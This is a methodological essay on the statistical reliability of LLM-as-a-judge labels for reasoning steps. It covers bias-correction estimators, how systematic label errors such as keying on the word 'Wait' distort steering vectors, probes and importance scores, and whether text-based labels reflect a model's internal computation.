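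Differential error must be common in these tasks to produce the 26% figure. If a judge made errors equally often in both groups, a comparison with no true difference would seldom appear to have one. How Baumann and colleagues formed their groups may contribute, since about half the splits depend on whether a text contains a keyword such as "Trump", and a model may respond to the keyword itself. But reasoning research has the same problem when it compares models or conditions that differ in how often they write "Wait".

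Accurate labels gave limited protection against the risk of wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict this risk, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions. Results near the usual significance threshold were the least reliable.

A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false significant difference by choosing the right model and prompt. At least one combination did so for 94% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, and for 70% when only the seven best models were used.

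The overall 31% is not a reliable estimate for current judges of reasoning steps. The study used old models to label tweets and manifestos, and most of the prompts gave no examples. It also counts a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are practically the same. It treats the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed.

Baumann and colleagues then tested ways to reduce the risk with human labels. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-difference rate was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections lowered it to around the intended 5%, but increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall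 error rate, about 20%. This is surprising because the corrections are supposed to combine the advantages of both kinds of label.

### Correcting a rate

The most direct correction solves the first formula in this section for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. If GPT-5 labels 16.0% of steps as checking, the corrected rate is (16.0 − 3.8) / 0.83, or 14.7%.

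The formula requires recall and the false-positive rate to be the same in the labeled sample as in the data it corrects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The study applied the judge's error rates to pairs from two human reviewers, although the sample used to measure those rates contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption that the rates are the same for these pairs as plausible but untested. Researchers make the same kind of assumption when they estimate a judge's error rates on one model's traces and use them to correct results for another model's.

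Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for fields such as astronomy and protein research, does not need separate estimates of recall and false positives. It measures how much the judge overcounts or undercounts in a random sample and subtracts that amount from the judge's rate. Give each step a 1 if it is a check and a 0 if it is not. Then:

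corrected rate = judge's rate in the full set − average of (judge's label − human label) in the sample

Suppose a judge labels 100,000 steps and marks 16.0% as checks. The correction works as follows:

1. People label 1,000 of those steps, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's labels.
2. The researcher compares the labels. The judge wrongly marked 32 of the 1,000 steps as checks and missed 19, so it counted 13 too many, an average excess of 1.3 percentage points.
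3. The corrected rate is 16.0 − 1.3 = 14.7%.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(V1/n + V2/N), where V1 is the variance of the differences between the judge's labels and the human ones, V2 is the variance of the judge's labels, n is the sample size and N is the size of the full set. With these numbers it is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for the human labels alone. Without the judge, it would take about 2,400 human labels to get the margin down to 1.4 points. The judge helps because the differences between its labels and the human ones vary less than the human labels do.

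For rare categories this advantage can disappear. If only 3% of steps are checks, the same judge makes mistakes on about 4% of steps, so subtracting its errors adds more noise than its labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

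With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The method uses the value of λ that gives the smallest margin. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all three corrections. The margins below come from those formulas, assuming 1,000 human labels, 100,000 judge labels and a judge with GPT-5's error rates.

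| Method | Margin if 14.7% of steps are checks | Margin if 3% are checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.2 points | ±1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.7 | ±1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 | ±1.2 |
| *PPI++* | ±1.3 | ±0.9 |

These margins treat every step as independent evidence, so real ones will be wider.

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct, so any mistake that people and the judge share stays in the corrected rate. If people see the judge's labels and approve too many of them, the measured excess and the correction will both be too small. As with any final test, the human-labeled sample should not be used to choose the judge or its prompt.

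Basic prediction-powered inference requires the sample to be drawn at random from the same steps that the study describes. Existing reference sets usually don't meet this requirement. ThinkARM's human-labeled sentences come from nine selected problems, so GPT-5's 1.3-point excess on those sentences may not hold for the other 91 problems.

### Correcting a comparison

To compare groups, a researcher needs to label a separate random sample from each. In the earlier example, two models both check in 10% of their steps, but their observed rates are 12.1% and 15.9%. In a random sample from each, the judge would overcount by about 2.1 points for the first model and 5.9 for the second, and subtracting these amounts brings both rates back to 10%. If the researcher labeled steps from only the first model and subtracted 2.1 points from both rates, the false difference of 3.8 points would remain. The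 Rogan–Gladen correction with the first model's error rates would increase it to 4.6 points, because it divides the difference by 0.83.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. These labels describe correctness rather than function, but they can be checked against an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma 3's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows estimates of this lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets for the last two methods.

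| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| *PPI++* with separate samples | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The uncorrected labels put the wrong model ahead, and a correction based on the judges' errors on one model's responses nearly doubled or more than doubled the mistake. Both judges accepted at least 97% of Qwen 2.5's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Because the two judges had the same rate for Gemma 3, the cause probably lies in its responses rather than in one judge. Perhaps some contained too little reasoning. The Gemma judge accepted no more of Gemma 3's correct responses than the other judge did, so the gap was not due to favoritism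 toward a related model.

Only *PPI++* got the direction right, but it overestimated the lead by about 9 points, and its intervals exclude the true value. Both judges were calibrated on the same random third of the questions, so an unrepresentative sample could explain why both estimates were too high by similar amounts. With judges this poor, the method relies mostly on the sample labeled by humans, or here by the answer key, so sampling error carries over into the estimate.

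Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but a small difference in J does not guarantee an accurate comparison. On math questions, the two models were nearly tied, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The uncorrected labels still showed Qwen 2.5 significantly ahead with both judges, as did the Rogan–Gladen correction using Qwen 2.5's error rates.

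### Design-based supervised learning

Many studies do more than compare two averages. They might test whether models check more on hard problems after accounting for trace length. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for regressions of this kind. It replaces each label with a corrected value, called a pseudo-outcome:

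pseudo-outcome = predicted label + (R / π) × (human label − predicted label)

R is 1 if a person labeled the step and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher would select that step for human labeling. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose steps for human labeling with known probabilities.
2. Divide the data into parts. For each part, use the human labels from the other parts to train a model that predicts the human label from the judge's label and any other useful information, such as the step's position.
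3. Calculate the pseudo-outcome for every step.
4. Run the regression on the pseudo-outcomes.

For a step without a human label, the pseudo-outcome is the prediction. Suppose people label 1% of steps, and one step has a prediction of 1 but a human label of 0. Its pseudo-outcome is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1), or −99. The correction is multiplied by 100 because each labeled step represents about 100 steps. A value of −99 makes no sense as a description of one step, but the corrections average out to the right amount across the whole dataset. If every step has the same chance of selection and the prediction is the judge's label, the average pseudo-outcome is essentially the prediction-powered estimate.

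The selection probabilities can differ between steps, so researchers can still sample a larger share of the steps a judge flags. In the earlier example, where people labeled 100 of 300 flagged steps and 300 of the other 9,700, the formula gives the same estimate of 337 checks. But every step must have some chance of being selected, including those the judge didn't flag.

Under these conditions, the estimates become unbiased as the data grow, however bad the judge is. A better judge only makes them more precise. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In a misinformation dataset, the model's labels were 78% accurate, and the category shares estimated from the uncorrected labels were off by 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals from those labels contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 human labels, the corrected intervals contained it in 96%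 of trials.

### Why human labels alone did better in the hacking study

Egami and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Baumann and colleagues, who tested the same correction and found that human labels alone usually did better. Much of the conflict arises because Egami and colleagues check whether an interval contains the true value, while Baumann and colleagues check whether the result is significant when it should be. If the true difference is 2 points and the corrected interval runs from −1 to 5, Egami and colleagues would count a success and Baumann and colleagues would count a missed difference.

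The loss of up to 60 percentage points in detected differences is also measured against uncorrected labels, which produced many false differences, so some of the precision lost through correction was not real.

In large samples, a well-tuned correction should in theory do at least as well as human labels alone. But with only 100 human labels, design-based supervised learning has to train its prediction model on a fraction of them. Even in Egami and colleagues' experiments, its advantage at that size was small. Its typical error on the misinformation data was 4.3 points, against 5.0 for human labels alone, and on several tasks where the model was less accurate, the two methods' errors were nearly equal. Many of Baumann and colleagues' tasks were hard for the models they used, so a correction could offer little improvement over human labels alone.

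A laxer test is only part of the explanation. When Baumann and colleagues varied the significance threshold, using 1,000 human labels without model labels still gave the best tradeoff between false and missed differences. But in their smaller datasets, 1,000 labels could cover up to 70% of the texts, so model labels could add little. In a study with 250,000 reasoning steps, 1,000 labels would cover 0.4%.

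The finding that 100 human labels protect against false differences is also of limited use. If a researcher labels 50 steps from each of two models that check about 10% of the time, the margin of error for the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the study will rarely report any difference, real or false.

For a judge with GPT-5's error rates, correction should usually be worthwhile, but comparing models still takes many human labels. With 1,000 human labels from each of the two models in the running example, prediction-powered inference gives a margin of error of about 2.2 points for the difference, against 2.6 for human labels alone. Reducing the corrected margin to 1 point would take about 5,000 labels per model, or 14 hours of labeling for each at ten seconds a step. Researchers should choose between human labels alone and a corrected estimate before seeing the results, since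 trying both and reporting the one that reaches significance would be another way to produce a false finding.

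## Errors in probes, steering vectors and importance scores

To correct a rate, a researcher only needs to know how many steps the judge wrongly included and how many it missed. For a steering vector or a probe, it also matters which steps the judge got wrong. If a judge mislabels 40 calculations as checks, the damage is small when they are typical calculations and much larger when all 40 open with "Wait".

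### What label errors do to a steering vector

Researchers usually build steering vectors with the difference-of-means method. They average the model's activations over the steps with a given label, average them over the steps without it, and subtract the second average from the first. The subtraction cancels out whatever the two groups have in common, such as being about mathematics.

Suppose the judge's errors are random, in the sense that the steps it wrongly adds are typical non-members and the ones it misses are typical members. Let M be the average activation of true members and O the average of all other steps. Let p be the judge's precision and q the share of true members among the steps it left unlabeled. Then:

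average of labeled steps = p × M + (1 − p) × O

average of unlabeled steps = q × M + (1 − q) × O

steering vector = (p − q) × (M − O)

Perfect labels would give M − O, so random errors shorten the vector but leave its direction alone. In the earlier 1,000-step example, the judge flagged 50 steps as backtracking and got 30 right, so p is 0.60. It missed 20 of the 950 steps it left unlabeled, so q is 0.02. The vector keeps 58% of its length. (That is also the judge's kappa, and the two always match when the judge and the humans use the label equally often.)

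If a judge wrongly adds far more steps than it misses, its labels still give the right direction, as long as the added steps are typical.

Venhoff and colleagues rescale each of their vectors to the length of the model's average activation, which removes the shrinkage completely. They also subtract the average of the full dataset instead of the average of the unlabeled steps, so random misses only reduce the number of examples. Rescaling can't remove chance variation, however. An average over a limited number of steps is always a little off, and lengthening a shortened vector magnifies that error too. With the judge in the example, a researcher would need about three times as many steps (1 / 0.58²) to get as clean a vector as perfect labels would give.

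Systematic errors change the direction. Take the earlier case in which 100 of 1,000 steps are checks, and 60 of the checks and 40 of the other steps contain the word "Wait". Assume that checking shifts the activations in one direction, that the word "Wait" shifts them in another, and that the two shifts add up. Three sets of labels then give three different mixtures:

| Labels | Weight on checking | Weight on "Wait" |
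|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 60% recall and precision, random errors | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 60% recall and precision, every step with "Wait" labeled as a check | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The last two judges have the same recall, precision and kappa, but their errors affect the vector differently. Random errors leave the two weights in the same proportion as perfect labels do, while the cue-word judge produces a vector that mostly reflects the word "Wait". If the two directions are equally long and at right angles, this vector has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the one from perfect labels, which could easily be mistaken for a good match.

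Even perfect labels don't give a pure checking vector, because real checks contain "Wait" more often than other steps do. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting unlabeled from labeled steps separately among steps with and without "Wait", then averaging the two results. With perfect labels, this leaves only the checking direction. With the cue-word judge, the comparison is impossible because every step with "Wait" has the label and no other step does, but that failure is a useful warning.

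The size of the tilt depends on what the wrongly added steps have in common. GPT-5 wrongly labeled 253 ThinkARM sentences as Verify, and 53 of them were Monitor sentences such as "Hmm". If the errors had been spread evenly over the sentences that weren't Verify, about 17 would have been Monitor sentences. But those 53 are only 4% of the sentences GPT-5 labeled Verify, so they would tilt a vector only slightly. The counts don't show whether the other 200 share a misleading word, which would be the more serious problem.

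With a reference set, researchers can build the vector twice from the same steps, once with the judge's labels and once with the human labels, and compare the directions. Both vectors will be noisy with only a few hundred steps, so researchers should also compare two vectors built from separate halves of the human labels to see how much difference noise alone makes.

### When one judge picks the examples and scores the result

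Venhoff and colleagues use GPT-4o's labels to choose the activations, and some features of their method make the result sensitive to wrong labels. For example, they include the token just before each labeled span because the model moves into the new behavior there. The model also predicts the span's first word at that token, so if GPT-4o tends to label spans that open with "Wait", the activations will contain whatever makes the model write "Wait".

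Their formula also gives every trace with at least one labeled span the same weight. Suppose 100 traces contain five real backtracking spans each, all labeled correctly, and another 50 contain no backtracking but get one wrong label each. Precision is 91% of spans (500 of 550), but the 50 traces with a wrong label make up a third of the average.

The researchers take one precaution against vectors that represent particular words. They avoid early layers where the vectors closely resemble the model's stored representations of individual tokens. This resemblance occurred in one of their models, which is based on Llama. Avoiding those layers probably helps, but a vector from a middle layer can still represent a tendency to write "Wait" a moment later.

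The paper's printed annotations give some reason to worry that wording affects the labels. In a response about drawing hearts from a deck of cards, GPT-4o applied "uncertainty estimation" to two spans. One is "Hmm, let's see," and the other begins to divide 52 by 6 and then suggests that "maybe I should compute it step by step". The paper defines the category as the model stating its own uncertainty, but the second span reads more like a plan that contains the word "maybe". Two spans are weak evidence, but this kind of error would bias the uncertainty vector.

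To test the vectors, Venhoff and colleagues added them to or subtracted them from the activations of three models on 50 new tasks, then measured how the share of tokens showing each behavior changed. They don't say outright that GPT-4o made this measurement, but it almost certainly did, because they describe it as the annotator for their experiments and print steered responses with the same labels.

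That makes the evaluation circular in the way the first section described. If the vector made the model open 60 more of its ordinary calculations with "Wait", the cue-word judge from the table would count 160 checks instead of 100, although the model checked as often as before. Subtracting the vector would remove the word and lower the count. The paper's main evidence is that behaviors such as backtracking rise with positive steering and fall with negative steering, but a vector that only changes how often the model writes a particular word could produce the same pattern. Testing on new tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the judge would make the same errors there.

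The printed example of steering on "adding knowledge" gives some support to that vector. GPT-4o gave the label to 5 of 21 spans in the ordinary response and 8 of 13 in the positively steered one. The steered response does recall more, including the four suits, the formula for combinations and the hypergeometric distribution. The effect of negative steering is less clear. The number of knowledge spans fell to 2, but the response was also much shorter, so their share stayed about the same (24% before, 25% after). One of the two also wrongly gives the number of non-heart cards as 27 instead of 39. Readers can check all this in a few minutes, so it would be useful to print more steered responses, especially for backtracking.

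### A steering study that tested its judge

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, build their steering vectors without step labels. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set (here 65,536). They then search for features that produce a particular strategy, such as backtracking or verifying an answer in a different way.

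The search first keeps features that raise the probability of words typical of the strategy, which leaves about 140 to 360 candidates per model. The researchers then steer with each candidate on a small set of math problems, and GPT-4o compares the result with an unsteered continuation. A feature counts as successful if GPT-4o finds the strategy more often in the steered text. Cue words and GPT-4o's judgments therefore both influence which features are selected, even though the search uses no step labels.

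The researchers took more care than most with the final test. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) voted on each result. Three human raters also compared 200 steered outputs with their unsteered baselines, 40 for each of five strategies, and agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.78. The judges agreed with the human raters 82% of the time on average, ranging from 75% for planning to 85% for verification.

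This is much better than no evidence, but 82% is raw agreement. If the people and the judges each called 80% of the outputs successful, about the success rate in the main experiment, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.44.

The comparison was also not blind. The judges' prompt describes the task as evaluating an intervention, names the intended strategy, and labels the two texts "Before Intervention" and "After Intervention". These labels tell a judge biased toward reporting success which text to favor. The human raters were also asked whether the steered output showed more of the strategy, so they may have had the same expectation. Hiding which text is which and shuffling the order would be easy.

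Because GPT-4o had helped choose the features, Fang, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without it and counted a success only if the other two judges agreed. Success rates fell by about 4 percentage points, as expected under a stricter rule, and the lead over other methods barely changed. This is a good way to check for circularity, although it can't remove a bias that all three judges share.

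Their most useful comparison for the cue-word problem is with a method that only makes a strategy's typical words more likely. They also tested steering vectors built with Venhoff and colleagues' method. The table shows success rates averaged over two models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Backtracking | Exploring a hypothesis | All five strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making typical words more likely | 35% | 52% | 45% |
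| Difference-of-means vector | 66% | 52% | 67% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 77% | 66% | 81% |

The vectors beat the word-boosting method by 22 points overall, so the judges clearly do more than count keywords. But for exploring a hypothesis, the vectors did no better than boosting words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "suppose". Either the vectors had little effect beyond those words, or the judges couldn't tell the difference. For backtracking, the vectors did much better, but the boosted words were "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back", not "Wait", so this result doesn't rule out that backtracking vectors mostly produce "Wait".

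Another experiment used an answer key for scoring, so it didn't require a judge to identify strategies. The researchers took wrong answers, added the word "wait" to make the model continue, and counted how often it then reached the right answer. On one set of math problems, the Llama-based model corrected 21% of its errors with "wait" alone, 22% with "wait" and a difference-of-means vector, and 33% with "wait" and a sparse-autoencoder feature. The features must therefore do something beyond adding that word. The experiment doesn't show that they produce the strategies they are named for, because a model can reach the right answer in many ways.

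If a study has to use one judge throughout, the minimum safeguard is probably a blind human check of a mix of steered and unsteered steps. A vector built only from the suspected cue word is a good control. If it raises the judge's count as much as the real vector does, the count is not evidence of the behavior.

### How label errors affect probes

A probe depends on the labels twice, because it learns from them and researchers then test it against them. Suppose a probe gives the correct yes-or-no answer for 95% of steps, and the labels used to test it are wrong at random for 14% of steps, about the error rate of GPT-5 on the ThinkARM sentences. The probe matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

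0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 82.4%

The probe's true accuracy is much higher than its score. Even a perfect probe would score only 86% against these labels. A researcher who knows the labels' error rate can work out the probe's true accuracy from its score, but only if the label errors are unrelated to the probe's errors.

When the errors are systematic, the score can be too high instead. The judge described earlier labels every step containing "Wait" as a check, so a probe that only detects "Wait" scores 100% against the judge's labels. That probe scores 92% against the true labels and finds only 60 of the 100 checks. A probe that detects real checks perfectly scores 92% against the judge's labels, so a researcher who used those labels to choose between the two probes would pick the wrong one.

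Wrong labels also affect what a probe learns. Liu tested this with the medical traces whose errors Claude Haiku 4.5 had sorted into wrong facts and broken logic. Flipping 37% of these labels at random, to match how often two judges disagreed, lowered a probe's accuracy from 66.3% to 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With a third category added, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 47.6%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The smaller drop makes sense because the third category depends on how often the model answers a question correctly over repeated attempts, so the simulation did not flip those labels.

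The paper doesn't specify whether it scored the probe against the original labels or the flipped ones. If it used the flipped ones, the score should have dropped to about 54% even if the probe had learned just as well as before. The higher figure suggests that it used the original labels, or that "flipping" meant drawing new labels at random, which would leave many labels unchanged.

In either case, the result shows that a probe can tolerate a lot of random noise. Liu acknowledges that real annotators' disagreements may be more systematic than random flips, and they appear to be in the paper's data. When two stronger Claude models relabeled 100 traces, each moved about 56% of Haiku's "broken logic" cases to "wrong facts". A one-way shift like this would mislead a probe about the difference between the categories if the traces that moved had something in common, such as a misremembered fact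 early in the argument, but not by itself. Random flips can't simulate that, so a better simulation would flip the labels on which the judges disagree.

### Predictable labels can still be wrong

If a probe predicts labels well, the labels follow some pattern, but it may not be the one the researcher has in mind. In *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) use predictability to support their categories. They had GPT-4o-mini sort steps into the 13 types of their ReasonType scheme and trained small text classifiers to recognize individual types. For verification, exploration and "self-talk", they also trained classifiers on the same labels in shuffled order.

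The classifiers learned the real labels fairly well, with average precision and recall between 0.76 and 0.90. With shuffled labels, they hardly ever identified members of the category, for which precision and recall were at most 0.06. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini with their categories is a robust way to get the true labels.

The test can't support that conclusion because it only rules out labels that are unrelated to the text. Labels that depended only on whether a step contains "Wait" would pass easily, since simpler rules are easier for a classifier to learn. Labels for whether a step has an even number of words would also pass, if the classifier could count.

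Their comparison of judges on 1,000 steps is more informative. When GPT-4o-mini labeled the steps five times, kappa between its runs was 0.78, and the same measure for GPT-4o was 0.80. But kappa between the two models was only 0.60, and between GPT-4o-mini and two open models it was 0.46 and 0.39. Each GPT model therefore seems to apply the categories fairly consistently, but in its own way. A classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels would learn to apply the categories as that model does, and human labels would be needed to show whether this is what the researchers intended.

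This may not matter much for the paper's practical purpose, which is to save time. Belkhiter and colleagues count steps of one type as a model writes and stop it after a set number. If stopping after a few "verification" steps shortens the output and rarely loses a correct answer, the label is useful even if it isn't a valid measure of verification, though a claim that models verify too much would need a valid one.

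Jeong and colleagues tested whether a probe on activations finds anything that the words alone don't reveal. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen member of a category a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the model Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.937. A classifier given only which words a span contained scored 0.849, and one given only the span's position in the trace scored 0.718. Across three models, the probe outscored the word-based classifier by 0.041 to 0.097.

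So most of what the probe predicts is also available from simple word counts. Still, going from 0.849 to 0.937 cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 15% to 6%, which is a real improvement. They also ran several tests aimed at particular shortcuts:

- **Misleading words.** On spans containing words typical of a different operation, the Qwen3-8B probe still scored 0.919.
- **Similar wording.** They compared spans that had similar words but different labels with spans that had different words but the same label. The probe usually favored the shared label, clearly so for five of the eight operations.
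- **Mathematical notation.** On spans where half to three quarters of the tokens were digits or symbols, the score was 0.917. Arithmetic was the hardest to pick out.
- **Position.** Among spans from the same part of the trace, scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.973.

Any study that trains a probe on step labels could copy these tests. They make it unlikely that the probe only detects a few words, but the word-count classifier is a weak baseline. It ignores word order and everything before the span, while the activations reflect all the earlier text. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading text, so a strong enough model given the same text could presumably predict them as well as the probe does. A small language model that processes the span and the text before it would be a fairer baseline.

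All of these scores also measure agreement with GPT-5, which matched the human majority on only 76% of spans. If its errors had been spread evenly across the other seven categories, even a perfect probe could have reached an AUROC of only about 0.86. (Random errors multiply the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by p − q, the same factor that shortens a steering vector.) The actual score was 0.937, so either some of GPT-5's departures from the human labels follow a pattern that the probe can predict, or the human majority was often wrong. Such a pattern could be harmless, such as always confusing the same two neighboring operations, or it could be a tendency of GPT-5 that the probe has learned along with the categories. Testing the probe on human-labeled spans would help distinguish these possibilities, but 84 spans are too few.

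### What importance scores need labels for

In *Thought Anchors*, the labels play a smaller role than in the steering studies, because each sentence gets its importance score without them. Bogdan and colleagues chose 10 math problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solves some of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They then scored every sentence as follows:

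1. Run the model 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes a new sentence there and continues to an answer.
2. Keep only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, as measured by a program that compares sentences.
3. Run the model 100 times with the original sentence in place.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers. The score is 0 if the answers are distributed in the same way and rises as they diverge.

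In one of the problems, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first heads toward the wrong answer, 20. The sentence with the highest score in that trace begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value", and after it the model is far more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. A judge's labeling mistake could not change this result. The scores do have weaknesses unrelated to labels. For example, Bogdan and colleagues warn that they are noisy when fewer than about 10 runs produce a different sentence.

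The researchers use the labels to average the scores by category, and they report that planning and uncertainty management matter more than recalling facts or computing. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and the paper reports no human check of them. It does report a probe that predicts the labels on held-out problems with an F1 score of 0.71, averaged over the eight categories. This is the same kind of evidence as the shuffled-label test. The probe may well be detecting wording. It uses the model's last layer, where activations are closest to the choice of the next word, and the paper doesn't compare it with a classifier that sees only the text.

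A second model showed the same ranking on the same problems. This makes a fluke less likely, but a biased judge could still explain both rankings if GPT-4o labeled those traces too.

The boundary between uncertainty management and self checking is the most doubtful. Self checking scored low on importance, so it matters which sentences GPT-4o assigned to each category. In a trace about page numbers, it labeled "Let me go through each step again to make sure" as self checking, but labeled a later sentence that opens "Wait, but just to be thorough, let me check the hundreds place" as uncertainty management. Both announce a check, and the obvious difference is the word "Wait". The second sentence was influential, increasing the probability of the trace's final answer by 41 percentage points.

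The trace about binary digits has similar cases. GPT-4o labeled "Let me check that" as uncertainty management and "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self checking, so the word "Wait" doesn't fully account for the labels. It labeled all nine sentences that then repeat the earlier calculations as active computation. Of the 74 sentences printed, it labeled 13 as uncertainty management and only one as self checking.

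A made-up example shows how much labeling errors could matter. Suppose a judge labels 400 sentences as uncertainty, with an average importance of 5 in arbitrary units, and 150 as self-checking, with an average of 2. People then decide that 60 of the uncertainty sentences are really self-checking.

| | Uncertainty management | Self checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| After moving 60 sentences with average importance 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
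| After moving 60 sentences with average importance 10 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

The ranking stays the same if the 60 sentences are typical of their old category, but it reverses if they are the influential ones, even though only 11% of the labels in the two categories have changed. The second case is plausible because a check that finds a problem is likely to contain "Wait" and to change the answer, while one that confirms the result is likely to do neither. A judge that labels checks that find problems as uncertainty, and those that confirm results as checking, would make checking look unimportant.

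GPT-4o's prompt could also have linked its labels directly to importance, because it included the whole trace and asked which earlier sentences each sentence depends on. A judge may be more likely to label a sentence as planning when many later sentences build on it. This could create some of the relation between planning and importance that the study reports. Relabeling each sentence using only the text up to that point, without asking about dependencies, would show how much of the relation arises this way.

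The broader finding is safer than the ranking of neighboring categories. In the made-up example, uncertainty management and self checking together average 4.2 however the sentences are divided between them. Bogdan and colleagues could merge the two categories and test whether the result still outranks computing. Their study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, is less sensitive to the boundary between the two, because planning, uncertainty and self checking all received more attention than computing. The ranking also depends on how importance is measured. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, computing sentences had the largest effect.

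The 20 traces contain about 2,900 sentences. At ten seconds per sentence, one person could label them all in about eight hours. Two people could each label the full set independently with less effort than many reference sets require. The importance scores, which took the most resources to produce, would not have to change.

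## Whether a label on the text describes the model's computation

Suppose two people and a judge all label "Wait, let me check 15 × 17 again: 255" as checking. They agree perfectly, and they have read the sentence correctly. But the model's answer may already have been fixed at 255 before it wrote the sentence, and it might have given the same final answer even if the check had produced 265. The labelers' agreement can't rule this out because they all read only the text.

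In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. On a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted option B with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python code, the model first leaned toward the answer for Python 2, then took into account that the question specified Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. A judge could reasonably label steps in both traces as reconsidering.

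### Labels based on activations

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tries to label this difference automatically, for nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After every step, a program makes two yes-or-no decisions:

- **Has the model settled on the answer?** The program uses the "logit lens", which turns a layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the model's last. The model counts as settled if the correct answer has a probability above 0.3.
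- **Has the text stated the answer?** The program searches everything written so far for the correct answer.

The two decisions matched on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five categories, which can overlap. They also had three judges (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) sort 300 cases into the same categories.

| Category | Rule | Share of 168,302 mismatches | Share of judges' labels |
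|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The answer's probability hardly changes (by less than 0.02) | 58.0% | About 6% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps, but the text doesn't reflect it | 19.9% | About 6% |
| Contradictory states | The activations and the text clearly disagree | 15.5% | About 6% |
| Silent error correction | A run of mismatches ends without any revision in the text | 5.2% | 0.3% |
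| Premature convergence | The model settles at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% | 82.0% |

The judges agreed well with each other, with an AC1 of 0.78, but their majority label matched the activation-based label in only 24% of cases. The researchers conclude that confabulated steps look like real deliberation to anyone who reads only the text.

### What the 24% shows

The judges' labels don't support that conclusion. The judges usually chose premature convergence, which means that the model settled on its answer before stating it. So much of their disagreement with the program was about which kind of early commitment the model had made.

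The paper acknowledges that some of that disagreement arises because the judges gave each trace one label, while the program labeled individual steps. If a model settles on its answer at step 2 and states it at step 12, a judge could correctly label the trace premature convergence while the program correctly labels most of the steps in between as confabulated.

The 24% is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the mix of categories among the 300 cases. If there were 60 cases in each category, a judge that always chose premature convergence would match 20% of them. The judges' agreement with each other also partly reflects their tendency to choose that category, and Fleiss' kappa for their labels was only 0.36. The main text describes judges who saw only the trace, but according to an appendix they also received summary signals from the activation analysis, so it's unclear what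 they read.

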